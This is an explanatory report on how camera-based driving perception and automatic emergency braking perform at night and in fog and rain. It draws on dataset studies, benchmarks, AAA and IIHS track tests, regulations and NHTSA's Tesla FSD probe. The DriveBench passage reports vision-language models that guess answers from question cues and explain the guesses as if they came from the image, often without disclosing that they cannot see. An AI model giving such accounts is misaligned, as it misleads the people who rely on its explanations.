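Objects that produce their own light can be easier to detect at night. *A 360-degree Multi-camera System for Blue Emergency Light Detection* (2026) reports detection rates above 91 per cent by day and 99 per cent at night for flashing blue lights, as test vehicles passed each other. In the static tests, detection failed beyond 60 metres because the lamps covered too few pixels. Headlamps and tail lamps may be part of the reason cars are detected better than people at night.

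### What the label "night" covers

BDD100K gives each picture one label each for weather, time of day and type of scene, but none for how severe the conditions are, according to *Detector Operating Behavior Inference via Data-Space Sampling* (2026). A brightly lit shopping street and an unlit highway therefore both count as "night". The study used a group of pictures as a test only if it had at least 200 pictures and 500 people. City streets at night met this requirement, but highways and residential streets at night did not. A score for finding people "at night" in BDD100K therefore mostly reflects performance on city streets, which usually have street lamps.

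Suppose a detector finds 90 per cent of pedestrians under street lamps and 50 per cent on unlit roads. If 95 of every 100 labelled pedestrians are on lit streets, its night score is 0.95 × 90 + 0.05 × 50 = 88 per cent. On a test set with equal numbers of pedestrians on lit and unlit roads, the same detector scores 70 per cent. A buyer who saw only the 88 per cent score would greatly overestimate how well the detector works on an unlit country road, and comparing the two scores would suggest that the detector had improved or declined when it had not changed.

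Pictures that combine darkness with bad weather are even rarer. The BDD100K validation set has 3,274 night pictures taken in clear weather, 286 in rain and 7 in fog, and seven are too few to support any conclusion about foggy nights.

The night part of nuScenes is also small. The usual way to build it, according to *Selection, Not Fusion* (2026), is to take every scene whose description contains the word "night". This gives 587 labelled validation frames at night and 5,282 by day. Each scene lasts about 20 seconds and has two labelled frames per second, so the 587 frames come from only about 15 scenes. The study, which estimates distances from radar and camera, found that its ranking at night changed with the random starting point of training, and it claims no lead there.

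Some newer datasets divide the dark hours more finely. *Radar2Plan* (2026) scores twilight and dark separately on MAN TruckScenes, a dataset recorded from lorries. In *DarkDriving*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) controlled the lighting on a closed test field in China. They parked cars along the road and set up 12 lighting conditions, from no street lamps to lamps on both sides, with other cars' low beams, high beams or rear lights. An automated car followed the same paths by day and by night, which gave 9,538 pairs of pictures aligned to within centimetres.

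A general-purpose YOLOv11 detector scored an average precision of 0.316 for cars on the night pictures. Further training on clear daytime pictures from the same test field lowered its score to 0.166, even though it had now seen the roads before. The test is limited because its only labelled objects are parked cars and the recording car drove at about 9 miles per hour to avoid motion blur. The detection scores also combine all 12 lighting conditions, so they do not yet compare lit and unlit roads, although the pictures would allow it.

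### Locating objects in three dimensions

A car also has to know how far away an object is, which is difficult with cameras alone. In the nuScenes test, a detected box counts as correct if its centre lies close enough to the true centre on the ground. *Open-vocabulary 3D object detection with promptable segmentation* (2026) sets out the rules. Average precision is the mean over four limits of 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 metres. The main score, the nuScenes Detection Score (NDS), is half mAP and half a set of five errors:

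NDS = (5 · mAP + Σ (1 − min(1, error))) / 10

The five errors concern the position, size, direction, speed and state of detected objects. The nuScenes scoring rules leave out pedestrians more than 40 metres away and vehicles more than 50 metres away. With the reaction time and braking from the earlier fog example, a car can stop within 40 metres only if it is travelling at about 53 km/h or less. A good nuScenes score therefore doesn't show whether a detector can find pedestrians at motorway stopping distances.

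*Bridging Perspectives* (2025) compares two strong camera-only detectors by condition.

| Detector | Day (mAP) | Rain (mAP) | Night (mAP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse4Dv3 | 0.487 | 0.551 | 0.319 |
| DualViewDistill | 0.515 | 0.580 | 0.306 |

Both detectors did better in rain than by day. Rain doesn't help a camera, so the rainy scenes were probably easier in other ways. The rainy nuScenes pictures that Tremblay and colleagues checked showed no visible falling rain. At night the two detectors lost 34 and 41 per cent of their daytime mAP. DualViewDistill was ahead by day and slightly behind at night, but with so few night drives the night gap could easily be chance. These results are for a small version that takes 704 by 256 pixel images. The largest version of DualViewDistill reached 0.621 on the whole nuScenes test set, but it is not included in the comparison by condition.

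The loss is far greater for a detector trained only on daytime images. In *Benchmarking and Improving Bird's Eye View Perception Robustness in Autonomous Driving*, Xie, Kong and colleagues (2024) trained an older detector, FCOS3D, on daytime nuScenes scenes. Its NDS was 0.387 on other daytime scenes and 0.085 at night. Its mAP fell from 0.305 to 0.016, a loss of 95 per cent. The error terms account for 0.077 of the night NDS, so the combined score understates how badly the detector failed.

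Wang and colleagues tested BEVDepth, a later camera-only detector, after training on daytime data. Its average precision at night was 0.134, compared with 0.435 for a related detector that also used radar.

### Simulated weather against real weather

Xie and colleagues built the RoboBEV test suite by altering the nuScenes validation images in eight ways, each at three severities, and ran 30 camera-only models on it. The next table shows the percentage of their NDS on the unaltered images that three of the detectors kept, averaged over the severities.

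| Detector | Clean NDS | Fog | Motion blur | Dark | Snow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DETR3D | 0.422 | 93 | 63 | 66 | 45 |
| BEVFormer (base) | 0.517 | 79 | 52 | 49 | 36 |
| BEVerse (Swin-T) | 0.467 | 60 | 57 | 13 | 14 |

BEVerse beat DETR3D on clean images, but its accuracy fell sharply in simulated darkness. Detectors that first estimate a distance for every pixel lost the most accuracy, and their distance errors were largest in simulated snow and darkness. A wrong distance puts an object in the wrong place on the road even if the detector recognises it.

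In RoboBEV, simulated snow lowered performance more than simulated darkness for 17 of the 22 detectors. In the ACDC detection test, real snow lowered performance much less than real night. The two tests differ in task, models and data, so the comparison is loose, but a tester who used RoboBEV to decide which condition to worry about would probably choose snow rather than night.

To check the realism of their simulated images, Xie and colleagues compared the spread of pixel values in them with that in real bad-weather images, and found similar trends. This is weak evidence, because their own results show that motion blur barely changes that spread yet greatly reduces accuracy. They also trained FCOS3D on simulated damage and tested it on real night scenes. Its NDS rose by 46 per cent, from 0.085 to 0.125, which they take as support for the simulation. Its mAP rose only from 0.016 to 0.027,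 so the detector still missed nearly everything.

The correlations that Agnihotri and colleagues measured between simulated and real conditions raise a similar doubt. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in one score that the other accounts for. Models' scores in simulated snow account for about 75 per cent of the variation in their scores in real snow. The share is 12 per cent for simulated and real fog, and 7 per cent for changed brightness and real night. The last figure isn't surprising, because the brightness operation in ImageNet-C makes pictures lighter.

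Foggy Cityscapes simulates fog more realistically than an overlay because it uses the fog formula with estimated distances, but training on it did not help in the ACDC test. A model trained on Foggy Cityscapes scored an mIoU of 45.6 in real fog, against 46.4 for RefineNet trained on the clear originals. Another method, which also used real foggy pictures from Zurich, reached 51.2. The gap between simulated and real fog may come from the distance maps, the cameras or the streets rather than the fog formula.

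Fully rendered scenes can be too easy. *WorkIng* (2026) trained and tested the same camera-only detector, PETR, on highway work zones. PETR scored an mAP of 0.56 on scenes from the CARLA driving simulator and 0.37 on real daytime recordings.

None of these studies matched simulated blur with naturally blurred night pictures, so it is unknown whether a model's score under motion blur predicts its score on a dark bend. For fog and darkness, scores on simulated images can reveal a weakness, but they are not good enough to estimate how much accuracy a car will lose.

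### Models that plan the path

End-to-end driving models plan a path directly from camera images. Researchers usually test them open-loop, by comparing the planned path with the one the human driver took in a recording that the plan cannot affect. A planned path that would have hit another road user's recorded position counts as a collision.

*RoboDriveVLM* (2025) applied simulated damage to the pictures that vision-language models use for planning. For one model, the planned path was on average 0.69 metres from the human driver's path on clean pictures and 0.94 metres at the strongest darkness, and the collision rate rose from 0.29 to 0.54 per cent. Fog raised the collision rate to 0.42 per cent at the mildest setting and only slightly further, to 0.45 per cent, at the strongest. As rain became more severe, the average distance fell slightly, from 0.79 to 0.75 metres, but the collision rate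 rose from 0.44 to 0.48 per cent, so paths closer to the human driver's were not necessarily safer.

*GraphWorld* (2026) reports much lower collision rates for its own planner, 0.17 per cent in simulated snow and fog and 0.16 per cent in rain. It uses a test set called nuScenes-C, which has 27 kinds of image corruption at five severities. RoboBEV's test set is also called nuScenes-C but has eight kinds at three severities, so scores from the two sets are not comparable. Low open-loop collision rates are also hard to interpret without a baseline, because the car mostly drives straight in ordinary recordings and a planner that hardly used its images could often do the same.

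*Radar2Plan* compared camera-based and radar-based planners on recordings that include real fog and heavy snow. The radar-only planners were closer to the recorded path in 19 of 20 comparisons in bad weather. In heavy snow, the best path of the camera-only planners was 6 to 16 metres further from the recorded path than that of the radar-only planners. That is a far larger error than any in the simulated tests, although the recordings, planners and measures differ.

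### Vision-language models and answers without a picture

Vision-language models can also answer questions about a driving scene, such as whether the car ahead is turning. In *Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?*, Xie, Kong and colleagues (2025) built DriveBench to test whether such answers depend on the pictures. DriveBench has 19,200 pictures and 20,498 questions, based on nuScenes scenes. The researchers tested 12 models on clean pictures, pictures with 15 kinds of simulated damage, and completely black pictures.

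In the source data, about 79 per cent of the correct answers about the car's own behaviour were "going straight", so a model could score well by always giving that answer. Xie and colleagues rebalanced the answers, removed questions that need several frames, and favoured questions that GPT-4o, one of the tested models, could interpret from a single picture.

Damaging the pictures lowered people's scores much more than models' scores. On questions about how the car should steer and at what speed, people's score fell from 69.5 to 54.1 when the pictures were damaged, while GPT-4o's fell from 45.4 to 44.3. GPT-4o scored 50.0 with black pictures, higher than with clear ones. Another language model gave these scores, out of 100, for the answer and its explanation. People gave no explanations, so their scores are hard to compare with the models'. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions about moving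 objects avoids that problem. These questions had three options, so guessing would be right a third of the time.

| Model | Clear pictures (%) | Black pictures (%) |
|---|---|---|
| People | 93.3 | not tested |
| GPT-4o | 59.0 | 59.5 |
| Qwen2-VL, 7 billion weights | 59.0 | 56.5 |
| LLaVA-1.5, 13 billion weights | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| Qwen2-VL, 72 billion weights | 60.0 | 23.5 |
| Phi-3 | 54.5 | 17.5 |

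The questions named the camera and the object's position in the picture, which gave clues to the answer. An object in the middle of the front camera's view is probably driving ahead in the same lane, and a model can guess this without using the image. The models then explained their guesses as if the guesses were based on the image.

Phi-3 and the larger Qwen2-VL may be the safer models despite having the lowest accuracy in the right-hand column, because their scores may reflect refusals, which count as errors and can push accuracy below the guessing level.

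Xie and colleagues then reworded the questions to mention the damage, for example by asking about objects "in the snowy day". GPT-4o's accuracy fell by 13 points for dark pictures and 9 for foggy ones, and some models now answered that they could not tell. When asked outright, the models could often name the problem, but they seldom mentioned unprompted that they could not see properly. The smaller Qwen2-VL picked the right kind of weather or lighting damage in 77 per cent of cases. LLaVA-1.5 also recognised the damage fairly well, but answered "going ahead" whatever the picture showed.

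DriveBench tested models that are now old, on images with simulated damage. *ObsDriveBench* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used data from real bad weather, with more than 13,000 questions about what the sensors can still observe, where objects are and which action is safe. Existing vision-language models did consistently worse in these conditions. DriveBench's finding of almost no loss is therefore weak evidence of how such models cope with real fog or snow.

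A newer test shows that models can still score well for the wrong reason. In *Do VLMs Really Look at the Road?* (2026), the strongest models scored 76 to 78 per cent overall, and every model did better on night scenes than on clear days. Many of the weather questions ask whether the driver should take a precaution, such as switching on the headlamps or slowing down, and at night the right answer is usually yes. A model that tends to answer yes will therefore score well on night scenes and make its mistakes on clear days, even though those images are the easiest to see.

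## Track tests of automatic braking in darkness and rain

A track test covers the whole car, including its headlamps, its sensors other than cameras and its rule for when to brake, which a score on recorded images leaves out. The tester drives the car towards a dummy at a set speed and records whether it warns the driver, brakes or hits the dummy. Most of these tests are of automatic emergency braking, which applies the brakes when a crash is imminent and the driver has not reacted. In 2019, four popular cars hit the dummy in all 16 night runs. Their successors avoided it in about 60 per cent of night runs in 2025, but reflective clothing on the dummy stopped some cars from braking at all.

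### Setting up a run

The American Automobile Association (AAA), a federation of motoring clubs, describes its test procedure in *Automatic Emergency Braking with Pedestrian Detection* (2019). The adult dummy is 1.8 metres tall and has swinging legs, and its infrared reflectivity and radar echo resemble a person's. It rides across the road at 5 km/h on a low motorised platform. Light barriers on the approach start the platform so that the dummy reaches the centre of the car's path just as the car arrives, unless the car slows down.

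A run counts only if, over the last four seconds, the car stays within 0.5 mph of the set speed and within 10 centimetres of the centre of the lane. The driver does not touch the brake. AAA's engineers also cleaned the areas around the sensors every day, set the warning to its middle setting, and kept other objects at least 5 metres to the side of the lane's centre.

Recording warnings and braking separately shows how much each would help a driver. In daylight runs at 20 mph, the Chevrolet Malibu warned 2.1 seconds before impact on average but never braked noticeably. The Honda Accord warned only 0.7 seconds before impact, yet it avoided the dummy in three of five runs and touched it at 0.6 mph in a fourth. AAA estimates that a distracted driver needs 1.25 to 1.65 seconds to react to a warning and press the brake, so the Malibu's warning would usually have left such a driver a little time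 to brake, while the Accord's would have come too late.

### Four cars in the dark

At night, AAA tested the 2019 Malibu, Accord, Tesla Model 3 and Toyota Camry in four runs each at 25 mph, with low beams on a road without street lamps, under a bright moon. None of the cars warned or braked in any run, and they hit the dummy at 24 to 25 mph. Four runs per car is a small sample, but 16 failures in 16 runs leave little doubt that these cars, as a group, perform poorly in these conditions.

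All four cars had warned in every daylight run at 20 mph, so the missing warnings at night mean the failure probably came before the decision to brake. The system either did not detect the dummy or rejected the detection. All four owner's manuals included a caution that the system might not recognise pedestrians at night.

AAA repeated the night test with the 2024 Accord and the 2025 Malibu, Model 3 and Camry. Its *Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Evaluation* (2025) reports that the cars avoided the dummy in 60 per cent of runs. That is consistent with 12 of 20 runs, or five per car, although Streetsblog USA's *‘Embarrassment’: Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Still Flawed at Night* (2025) mentions six. With 20 runs the margin of error is about 21 percentage points either way, so the results certainly improved, but by an uncertain amount. The Camry did best and the Malibu worst.

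Testing at 25 mph makes the cars look better at avoiding pedestrians than they would be on faster roads. Streetsblog USA reports that more than 80 per cent of US pedestrian deaths between 2018 and 2022 occurred on roads with limits of 35 mph or more. With a reaction time of half a second and braking at 6 m/s², a car needs 16 metres to stop from 25 mph and 28 metres from 35 mph. Headlamp light weakens with the square of the distance, so a coat 28 metres away receives about a third as much light as a coat 16 metres away. A car that only just recognises the dummy in time at 25 mph will probably hit it at 35 mph.

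Crash records are consistent with the early track results. Pedestrian braking systems cut pedestrian crashes by 27 per cent overall but made almost no difference on dark roads, according to *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors*, a release from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that US insurers fund.

### Reflective clothing

In *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance*, Kidd and Spivey (2025) of IIHS tested whether better lighting or more visible clothing would help cars brake for pedestrians at night. Three 2023 models, a Honda CR-V, a Mazda CX-5 and a Subaru Forester, were each driven at 40 km/h (25 mph) toward a pedestrian dummy crossing the car's path.

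The dummy wore white clothes, plain black clothes, black clothes under a reflective running jacket, or black clothes with reflective strips 3 centimetres wide on the limbs and major joints. The researchers used portable lights to vary the light falling on the crossing, testing at 0, 10 and 20 lux. US guidance recommends 20 lux for pedestrian crossings. The dummy crossed from either side of the road, so clothing, lighting and direction made 24 combinations with low beams. The researchers added two more combinations with high beams and black clothes.

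The CR-V hit the dummy in 84 per cent of 55 runs, the CX-5 in 88 per cent of 59 and the Forester in one of 53 (2 per cent). The researchers chose difficult conditions, so these percentages are not failure rates for ordinary roads. They also stopped testing a condition early when a car gave the same clear result twice, so conditions with mixed results got more runs.

The table shows how much speed the CX-5 lost before impact, as a percentage, and when the CR-V braked. All the runs shown used low beams.

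| Dummy's clothing | CX-5, no street lighting | CX-5, 10 lux | CX-5, 20 lux | CR-V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 30 | 31 | 84 | Only with street lighting |
| Black, reflective jacket | 53 | 58 | 62 | Never |
| Black, reflective strips | 0 | 0 | 0 | Never |
| White | about 34 | about 34 | about 34 | Only with street lighting |

Partial braking still helps. A 30 per cent reduction in speed turns an impact at 40 km/h into one at 28 km/h. In a press release on its earlier tests, AAA (2019) puts the risk of severe injury or death at 18 per cent for a pedestrian hit at 20 mph and 47 per cent at 30 mph.

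High beams helped both weaker cars when the dummy wore black and there was no street lighting. With them, the CX-5 slowed by 68 per cent instead of 30 per cent, and the CR-V slowed by 40 per cent instead of not at all.

The CR-V's result is surprising because the car had earned a good rating, "advanced", in IIHS's own night test. The dummies in that test wear black shirts and blue trousers (Carrier Management, 2025), and the car's rating with that outfit did not predict how it would respond to others.

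Optics partly explains the effect of the strips. They reflect light back towards the car's lamps, and the camera is close enough to the lamps to receive much of it. Black cloth reflects almost none. For a camera with a focal length of 2,000 pixels, a dummy 16 metres away is 225 pixels tall and each strip is about 4 pixels wide. The image therefore shows a few thin bright bars on a body nearly as dark as the road behind it.

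People are good at recognizing a pedestrian in the dark by reflective strips on the joints because the strips move in the pattern of a walking person. A detector that processes each image separately can't use that movement.

Kidd and Spivey could not look inside the software, but they suggest that it may have treated the strips as separate pieces instead of a whole person. This fits laboratory findings on global shape and distribution shift, since training images probably show few people as bright bars alone. But the software may also have classified the strips as road signs or marker posts, for which a car must not brake, or the camera may have shortened its exposure, darkening everything else.

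Two of the three cars had radar, but it did not prevent the failures. Cloth strips should hardly change a radar echo, so those systems probably braked only if the camera also detected the person. Subaru's system measures distance by comparing the views from two cameras. That may let it detect an obstacle before it recognises a person, though the study did not test this.

In AAA's 2025 tests, the dummy wore the fluorescent clothing with reflective strips that US road workers use. By day the cars avoided it in 95 per cent of runs. At night the clothing helped some cars avoid the dummy but stopped others from detecting it at all, and the Accord was among those that did worse. Since the same clothes caused no trouble in daylight, the problem must come from how they look under headlamps in the dark, not from their cut and pattern alone. Kidd and Spivey had wondered whether strips on a bright fabric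 would leave the human form intact, and for some cars they seem not to.

### Simulated rain

AAA tested automatic braking in simulated rain in 2021, with a stopped car, not a pedestrian, as the obstacle. Michigan Business Network's *Rained Out* (2021) reports collisions in 17 per cent of runs at 25 mph, and AAA Western and Central New York's *Rained Out* gives 33 per cent at 35 mph. In the same series, cars with lane-keeping assistance left their lane 69 per cent of the time.

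The engineers simulated rain with a nozzle that sprayed water over the windscreen in front of the camera. This isolates the effect of water on the glass. Evidence from rainy driving images suggests that this water is worse for a camera than falling streaks. Real rain also brings mist, reflections and longer braking distances, so it could cause more collisions. A stopped car is much easier to detect than a pedestrian because it is larger and reflects radar strongly, so the collision rates of 17 and 33 per cent are probably too low for a person crossing in similar rain.

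### What regulators and rating bodies require

In May 2024 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US car safety regulator, issued the standard FMVSS 127. According to National Law Review's *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*, new cars and light trucks must avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at up to 62 mph, detect pedestrians in daylight and darkness, and brake automatically for pedestrians at up to 45 mph. The night tests use low beams and then high beams, and the car travels at up to 60 km/h (37 mph) when the pedestrian is an adult crossing the road. From that speed, a car with the reaction time and braking assumed above needs 32 metres to stop, twice the distance in the AAA and IIHS tests.

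Carmakers do not yet have to meet the standard, and the compliance date for large manufacturers is September 1, 2029. NHTSA's release *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* (November 24, 2026) proposes moving that date to September 1, 2031, with another year for small manufacturers. Despite the title, the 2029 date stands until NHTSA issues a final rule, and the proposal is open to public comment. The agency's reasons for the delay include preliminary tests in which 2025 cars had trouble avoiding contact at high speed and in low light.

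Carmakers sued over the standard in January 2025, and the case was still pending in November 2026. Their main objection, according to the Reuters report *Les États-Unis proposent d'accorder aux constructeurs automobiles jusqu'en 2031* on Boursorama, is to the 62 mph requirement for vehicles ahead, not to the night pedestrian tests. They also warn of erratic braking, which is a reasonable concern because a system that brakes at the faintest hint of a person will also brake for shadows. Tests with a dummy on the track in every run can't reveal this problem, since a car that always braked would get a perfect score.

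*Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* (Perez, 2026) quotes the campaign group Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, which calls the delay unnecessary and dangerous. Buyers may get some information sooner, as *NHTSA delays new car rating updates for one year at industry request* in The Spokesman-Review reports that pedestrian braking will enter the US five-star ratings with the 2027 model year. AAA wants those ratings to include more night scenarios and dummies in high-visibility clothing.

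Euro NCAP, which rates new cars for European buyers, has run pedestrian tests at night since 2018. In its *Test Protocol – AEB VRU Systems* (2019), a dummy crosses under street lamps in one scenario and walks along an unlit road ahead of the car in another. The protocol allows no rain and requires visibility of more than 1 kilometre, which excludes fog by definition. It also rules out driving towards or away from direct sun. These rules make results repeatable, but a good score was no evidence of how a car would perform in rain, fog or glare. For 2026, Euro NCAP reorganised its ratings and added variations, called robustness layers, to the standard scenarios.

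### Choosing conditions worth testing

The other standard conditions are just as favourable. The road is flat and nearly empty, the sensors are clean and the headlamps are new. AAA found earlier that cloudy or yellowed headlamps give 20 per cent of their original light. The best possible signal-to-noise ratio varies with the square root of the light, so for an object lit only by those lamps it falls to 45 per cent of its original value.

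The tests are also limited by their use of mannequins built to a common specification. Kidd and Spivey warn that this may encourage manufacturers to tune their software to that specification. Greg Brannon, AAA's director of automotive research, told Streetsblog USA that carmakers keep getting better at passing the standard tests but that performance drops outside them.

Testing every missing condition would take too many runs, so testers need some way to choose which conditions to add. The IIHS design had 24 combinations with low beams. Adding two levels of rain and three speeds would raise that to 144, or 432 runs per car at three runs each.

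ISO 21448, an international standard from 2022, deals with hazards that arise when nothing in the car is broken but the design can't handle the situation, such as when a working camera's software doesn't recognise a pedestrian. The standard calls such weaknesses functional insufficiencies. A triggering condition is a circumstance that turns an insufficiency into dangerous behaviour. Developers look for insufficiencies, work out which conditions would trigger them, test those conditions, and then change the design or restrict where the system may operate. Because a list of known triggers is never complete, they also search for dangerous scenarios that nobody has thought of.

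If a detector needs a connected human outline, then reflective strips under headlamps, a black coat with a white bag, and a guardrail across a person's legs are all triggering conditions. An outside tester doesn't know the detector's weaknesses, but can infer possible ones from image tests and try the matching scenes on the track. If a model fails on silhouettes, for example, the tester could place the dummy in front of an oncoming car's headlamps.

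Triggering conditions can also interact. In fog with a visibility distance of 100 metres, a dummy 16 metres away keeps 62 per cent of its contrast, so a daytime run at 25 mph would barely test the camera. At the stopping distance from 100 km/h in the earlier fog example, the dummy keeps only about 10 per cent. A car could therefore pass a fog test at the usual track speed and still hit a pedestrian on a faster road in the same fog.

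## Crashes in reduced visibility and their investigation

Standard track tests exclude fog, dust and low sun, but drivers encounter these conditions, and some crash in them with a driver-assistance system switched on. The main US investigation of such crashes concerns Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), which steers, accelerates and brakes using only cameras while the driver supervises. NHTSA has linked FSD to nine crashes in poor visibility, one of them fatal. The agency is concerned that the software did not detect in time that the cameras' view was degraded.

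A crash in reduced visibility can have several causes at once. The software may miss an obstacle that the image still shows. Its degradation detection, which checks whether the sensors have a clear enough view, may fail or raise an alert too late. The driver may not be watching the road. The manufacturer's choice of sensors, alerts and driver monitoring affects all of these, and public records rarely contain enough to tell how much each one contributed.

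### From four crashes to nine

NHTSA opened investigation PE24031 on 17 October 2024. A federal rule, the Standing General Order, requires manufacturers to report certain crashes involving driver-assistance systems. Four of these reports described a Tesla that crashed after entering an area of reduced visibility with FSD active. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024) lists sun glare, fog and airborne dust as the kinds of condition involved. One crash killed a pedestrian and another involved a reported injury. The car in the fatal crash was a 2021 Model Y and the other three were Model 3s, according to *Feds Question Using Tesla FSD in Fog or Sun Glare*.

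On 18 March 2026 NHTSA closed this preliminary evaluation and opened an engineering analysis, EA26002. NHTSA must take this step before it can seek a recall, according to KSL's *US agency upgrades probe into 3.2 million Tesla vehicles over self-driving crashes*, but the step is not a finding that the cars are defective. The number of crashes had risen to nine, and the agency planned to examine six more recent incidents. The estimated number of cars covered had grown from 2.41 million to 3.20 million after NHTSA added the 2025 and 2026 models. The larger figure counts cars equipped with FSD, so it isn't evidence that the failure had become more common.

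Accounts of the injuries differ. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) lists one death, two "injury incidents" and one injured person. FOX 13 Seattle's *NHTSA heightens investigation into Tesla's driver-assistance system* reports two crashes with injuries besides the fatal one.

NHTSA's *Opening Resume ODI Report Identification Numbers* (2026) links no consumer complaints to the engineering analysis, so the case depends on crash reports, press coverage and information Tesla supplied.

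### What the agency found

Tesla began replacing cameras and radar with cameras alone in mid-2021. It developed a degradation detection system for the change and sent it to new and existing cars as a software update. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, this system either did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's answers also revealed more crashes in similar surroundings. In each of those, FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

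The summary does not separate crashes with no alert from those with a late one. The distinction matters more to an engineer than to the driver, because the causes can differ. A missing alert means that the system never detected the problem, or detected it without alerting the driver. A late alert can also result from a sudden change, such as a car rounding a bend into low sun, when even a good detector might have only a second or two to respond.

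With the slowest reaction that AAA estimates for a distracted driver, and the braking assumed earlier, a car at 100 km/h needs about 110 metres to stop. At that speed, a warning would have to come about four seconds before the car reached a stationary obstacle. In dense fog the obstacle may still be invisible at that distance, so the system has to warn about the fog.

The fatal crash happened on 28 November 2023. Tesla filed its report on the crash on 27 June 2024 and began work on an update to the degradation detection system the next day. The timing suggests that the crash prompted the update but does not prove it.

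By Tesla's own analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it. That is a weak result, because "might have affected" could mean an earlier alert that the driver still ignored, and Tesla identified no effect on the other six. Even if the nine crashes were a random sample, three out of nine would be compatible with a true share anywhere from about 7 to 70 per cent. If Tesla used some of them in designing the update, the share among new crashes could be lower.

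NHTSA states that the data raise concerns about both the original and the updated system. But the agency had no information on when Tesla deployed the update or which cars had it, so its concern about the updated version seems to rest mainly on Tesla's analysis of old crashes. One purpose of the engineering analysis is to examine cars that had the update.

The nine crashes are probably an undercount. Tesla told the agency that limits in its internal data and labelling prevented it from uniformly identifying all crashes with FSD engaged. Severe crashes can also be missing because Tesla's automatic reporting receives nothing if a crash destroys the equipment that sends data from the car, as Senator Markey's office points out in a letter about Tesla's crash data.

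Comparing FSD with a human driver in fog requires the distance each has driven in similar fog, so an undercount alone does not show that FSD is more dangerous. NHTSA has requested monthly mileage by driving mode and model since July 2024, but not mileage by weather, so even a complete answer would not give a crash rate for fog.

### What counts as reduced visibility

On 2 July 2026 NHTSA sent Tesla a letter with 24 requests, *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026). It defines reduced visibility as circumstances that the vehicle "cannot clear", such as airborne obscurants or light sources that keep the system from properly classifying objects or the path ahead. A footnote adds that a car may clear general rain with its wipers and darkness with its headlights, and that exposure compensation may deal with light shining into the camera.

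This definition leaves out much of what degrades a camera image. Wipers don't remove mist or reflections from a wet road, headlamps light a distant pedestrian only faintly, and a shorter exposure darkens everything in the shade. In the driving datasets, detectors lost more accuracy at night than in fog or rain. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, has also acknowledged that small, dark animals on grey asphalt are hard to detect in weak light, according to Yeniçağ's *Elon Musk'tan otonom sürüş itirafı*. The definition would probably exclude a crash on an unlit road in clear air, so the outcome of EA26002, whatever it is, will be poor evidence of how FSD performs at night.

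The alleged defect has also become narrower. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE24031-01* (2024) defined it as a failure to fully detect reduced visibility or to respond appropriately to it. The 2026 letter defines it as a failure to detect a degraded state and to warn the driver. Under the later wording, a car that warned its driver in good time and then hit a pedestrian would not show the alleged defect, even though it had failed to recognize the pedestrian.

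The agency also shortened the time window. The 2024 letter covered crashes in which FSD was active at any point in the 30 seconds before the crash, and the 2026 letter covers only the last 15 seconds. The 2026 definition is wider in one respect, because it includes crashes where only a later analysis revealed the poor visibility.

### Detection distances and crash data

NHTSA asks Tesla for the maximum distance at which FSD can detect an object and the maximum distance at which it can classify one, both in clear, well-lit conditions and in fog, smoke and glare. It also asks how accurately FSD measures relative speed in the same conditions. Where a condition varies in severity, NHTSA asks Tesla to state parameters such as visibility range, since a detection distance "in fog" could otherwise refer to thin mist.

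Separate figures for detection and classification would show how much depends on classifying the object. Suppose the software detects something at 80 metres but can classify it only at 40. At 100 km/h the car covers the 40 metres in between in 1.4 seconds. With a reaction time of half a second it needs 78 metres to stop, so it can stop in time only if it brakes before classifying the object.

The request does not state which object Tesla should use. A lorry covers many more pixels than a pedestrian, so a figure for lorries or cars could look reassuring even if the system detected people much later. The list also omits rain and darkness, consistent with the footnote. If Tesla does not have the requested measurements, it may supply comparable test data or explain how it expects performance to differ from ideal conditions.

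The letter also requests data on every crash that meets its definition. Some of it would help to separate the causes.

| Question about a crash | Material that NHTSA requested |
|---|---|
| Did the camera image still show the obstacle? | Video from the car, with and without annotations |
| Did the software represent the obstacle? | Recreations of the driver's display and of the planned path, including other road users |
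| Did the system notice that its view had worsened? | Visibility alerts of every type, including those the driver never sees |
| Did the warning leave time to react? | Time between the last visibility alert and the crash |
| Was the driver ready to take over? | Any data on driver engagement |
| Would a newer version have done better? | Which updates the car had, and Tesla's assessment of whether one of them would have helped |

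Logged alerts that drivers never see could be especially informative. An alert several seconds before impact shows that the system detected the degradation but did not adequately warn the driver, while the absence of one means that detection itself failed.

### A quieter alert

In 2024 Tesla changed the colour of the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. NHTSA has asked Tesla for its reasons and for any studies of how the changes affect safety. A silent yellow message may be enough to alert a driver who is already looking at the road and the display, but it is much less likely to alert one who is looking at a phone.

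False alarms are a possible reason for such a change. Suppose visibility is bad for one minute in every 1,000 and the system detects 95 per cent of those minutes. If it also raises an alarm in 1 per cent of the clear minutes, only about 9 per cent of its alarms are genuine, and drivers will learn to ignore them. Reducing false alarms to 0.1 per cent of clear minutes would raise the genuine share to 49 per cent. This usually means requiring stronger evidence before raising an alarm, which makes the system miss more of the bad minutes or report them later.

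Tesla must give the agency the thresholds that trigger an alarm in two versions of the software, called Legacy Vision Failsafe and Vision Failsafe Ranker, along with counts of correct alarms, false alarms and misses for each. The agency also asked how many training, validation and test examples showed fog, glare or airborne dust. If there were few, distribution shift would be a plausible cause of the missed alerts. Finally, the agency asked about changes that Tesla made to reduce unnecessary braking in poor visibility, and whether these led to more misses.

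### Tesla's case and the driver's part

Tesla's main defence is that the driver remains responsible. Newsday reports that the company has argued to regulators and in court that it repeatedly told drivers the system cannot drive the car by itself and that they must be ready to intervene at all times. By this argument, a driver who can see that fog has reduced visibility should take over without waiting for an alert. Claims Journal's *Tesla Faces Intensified US Safety Probe Over 'Full-Self Driving'* (2026) notes that Tesla did not immediately comment on the upgrade of the investigation.

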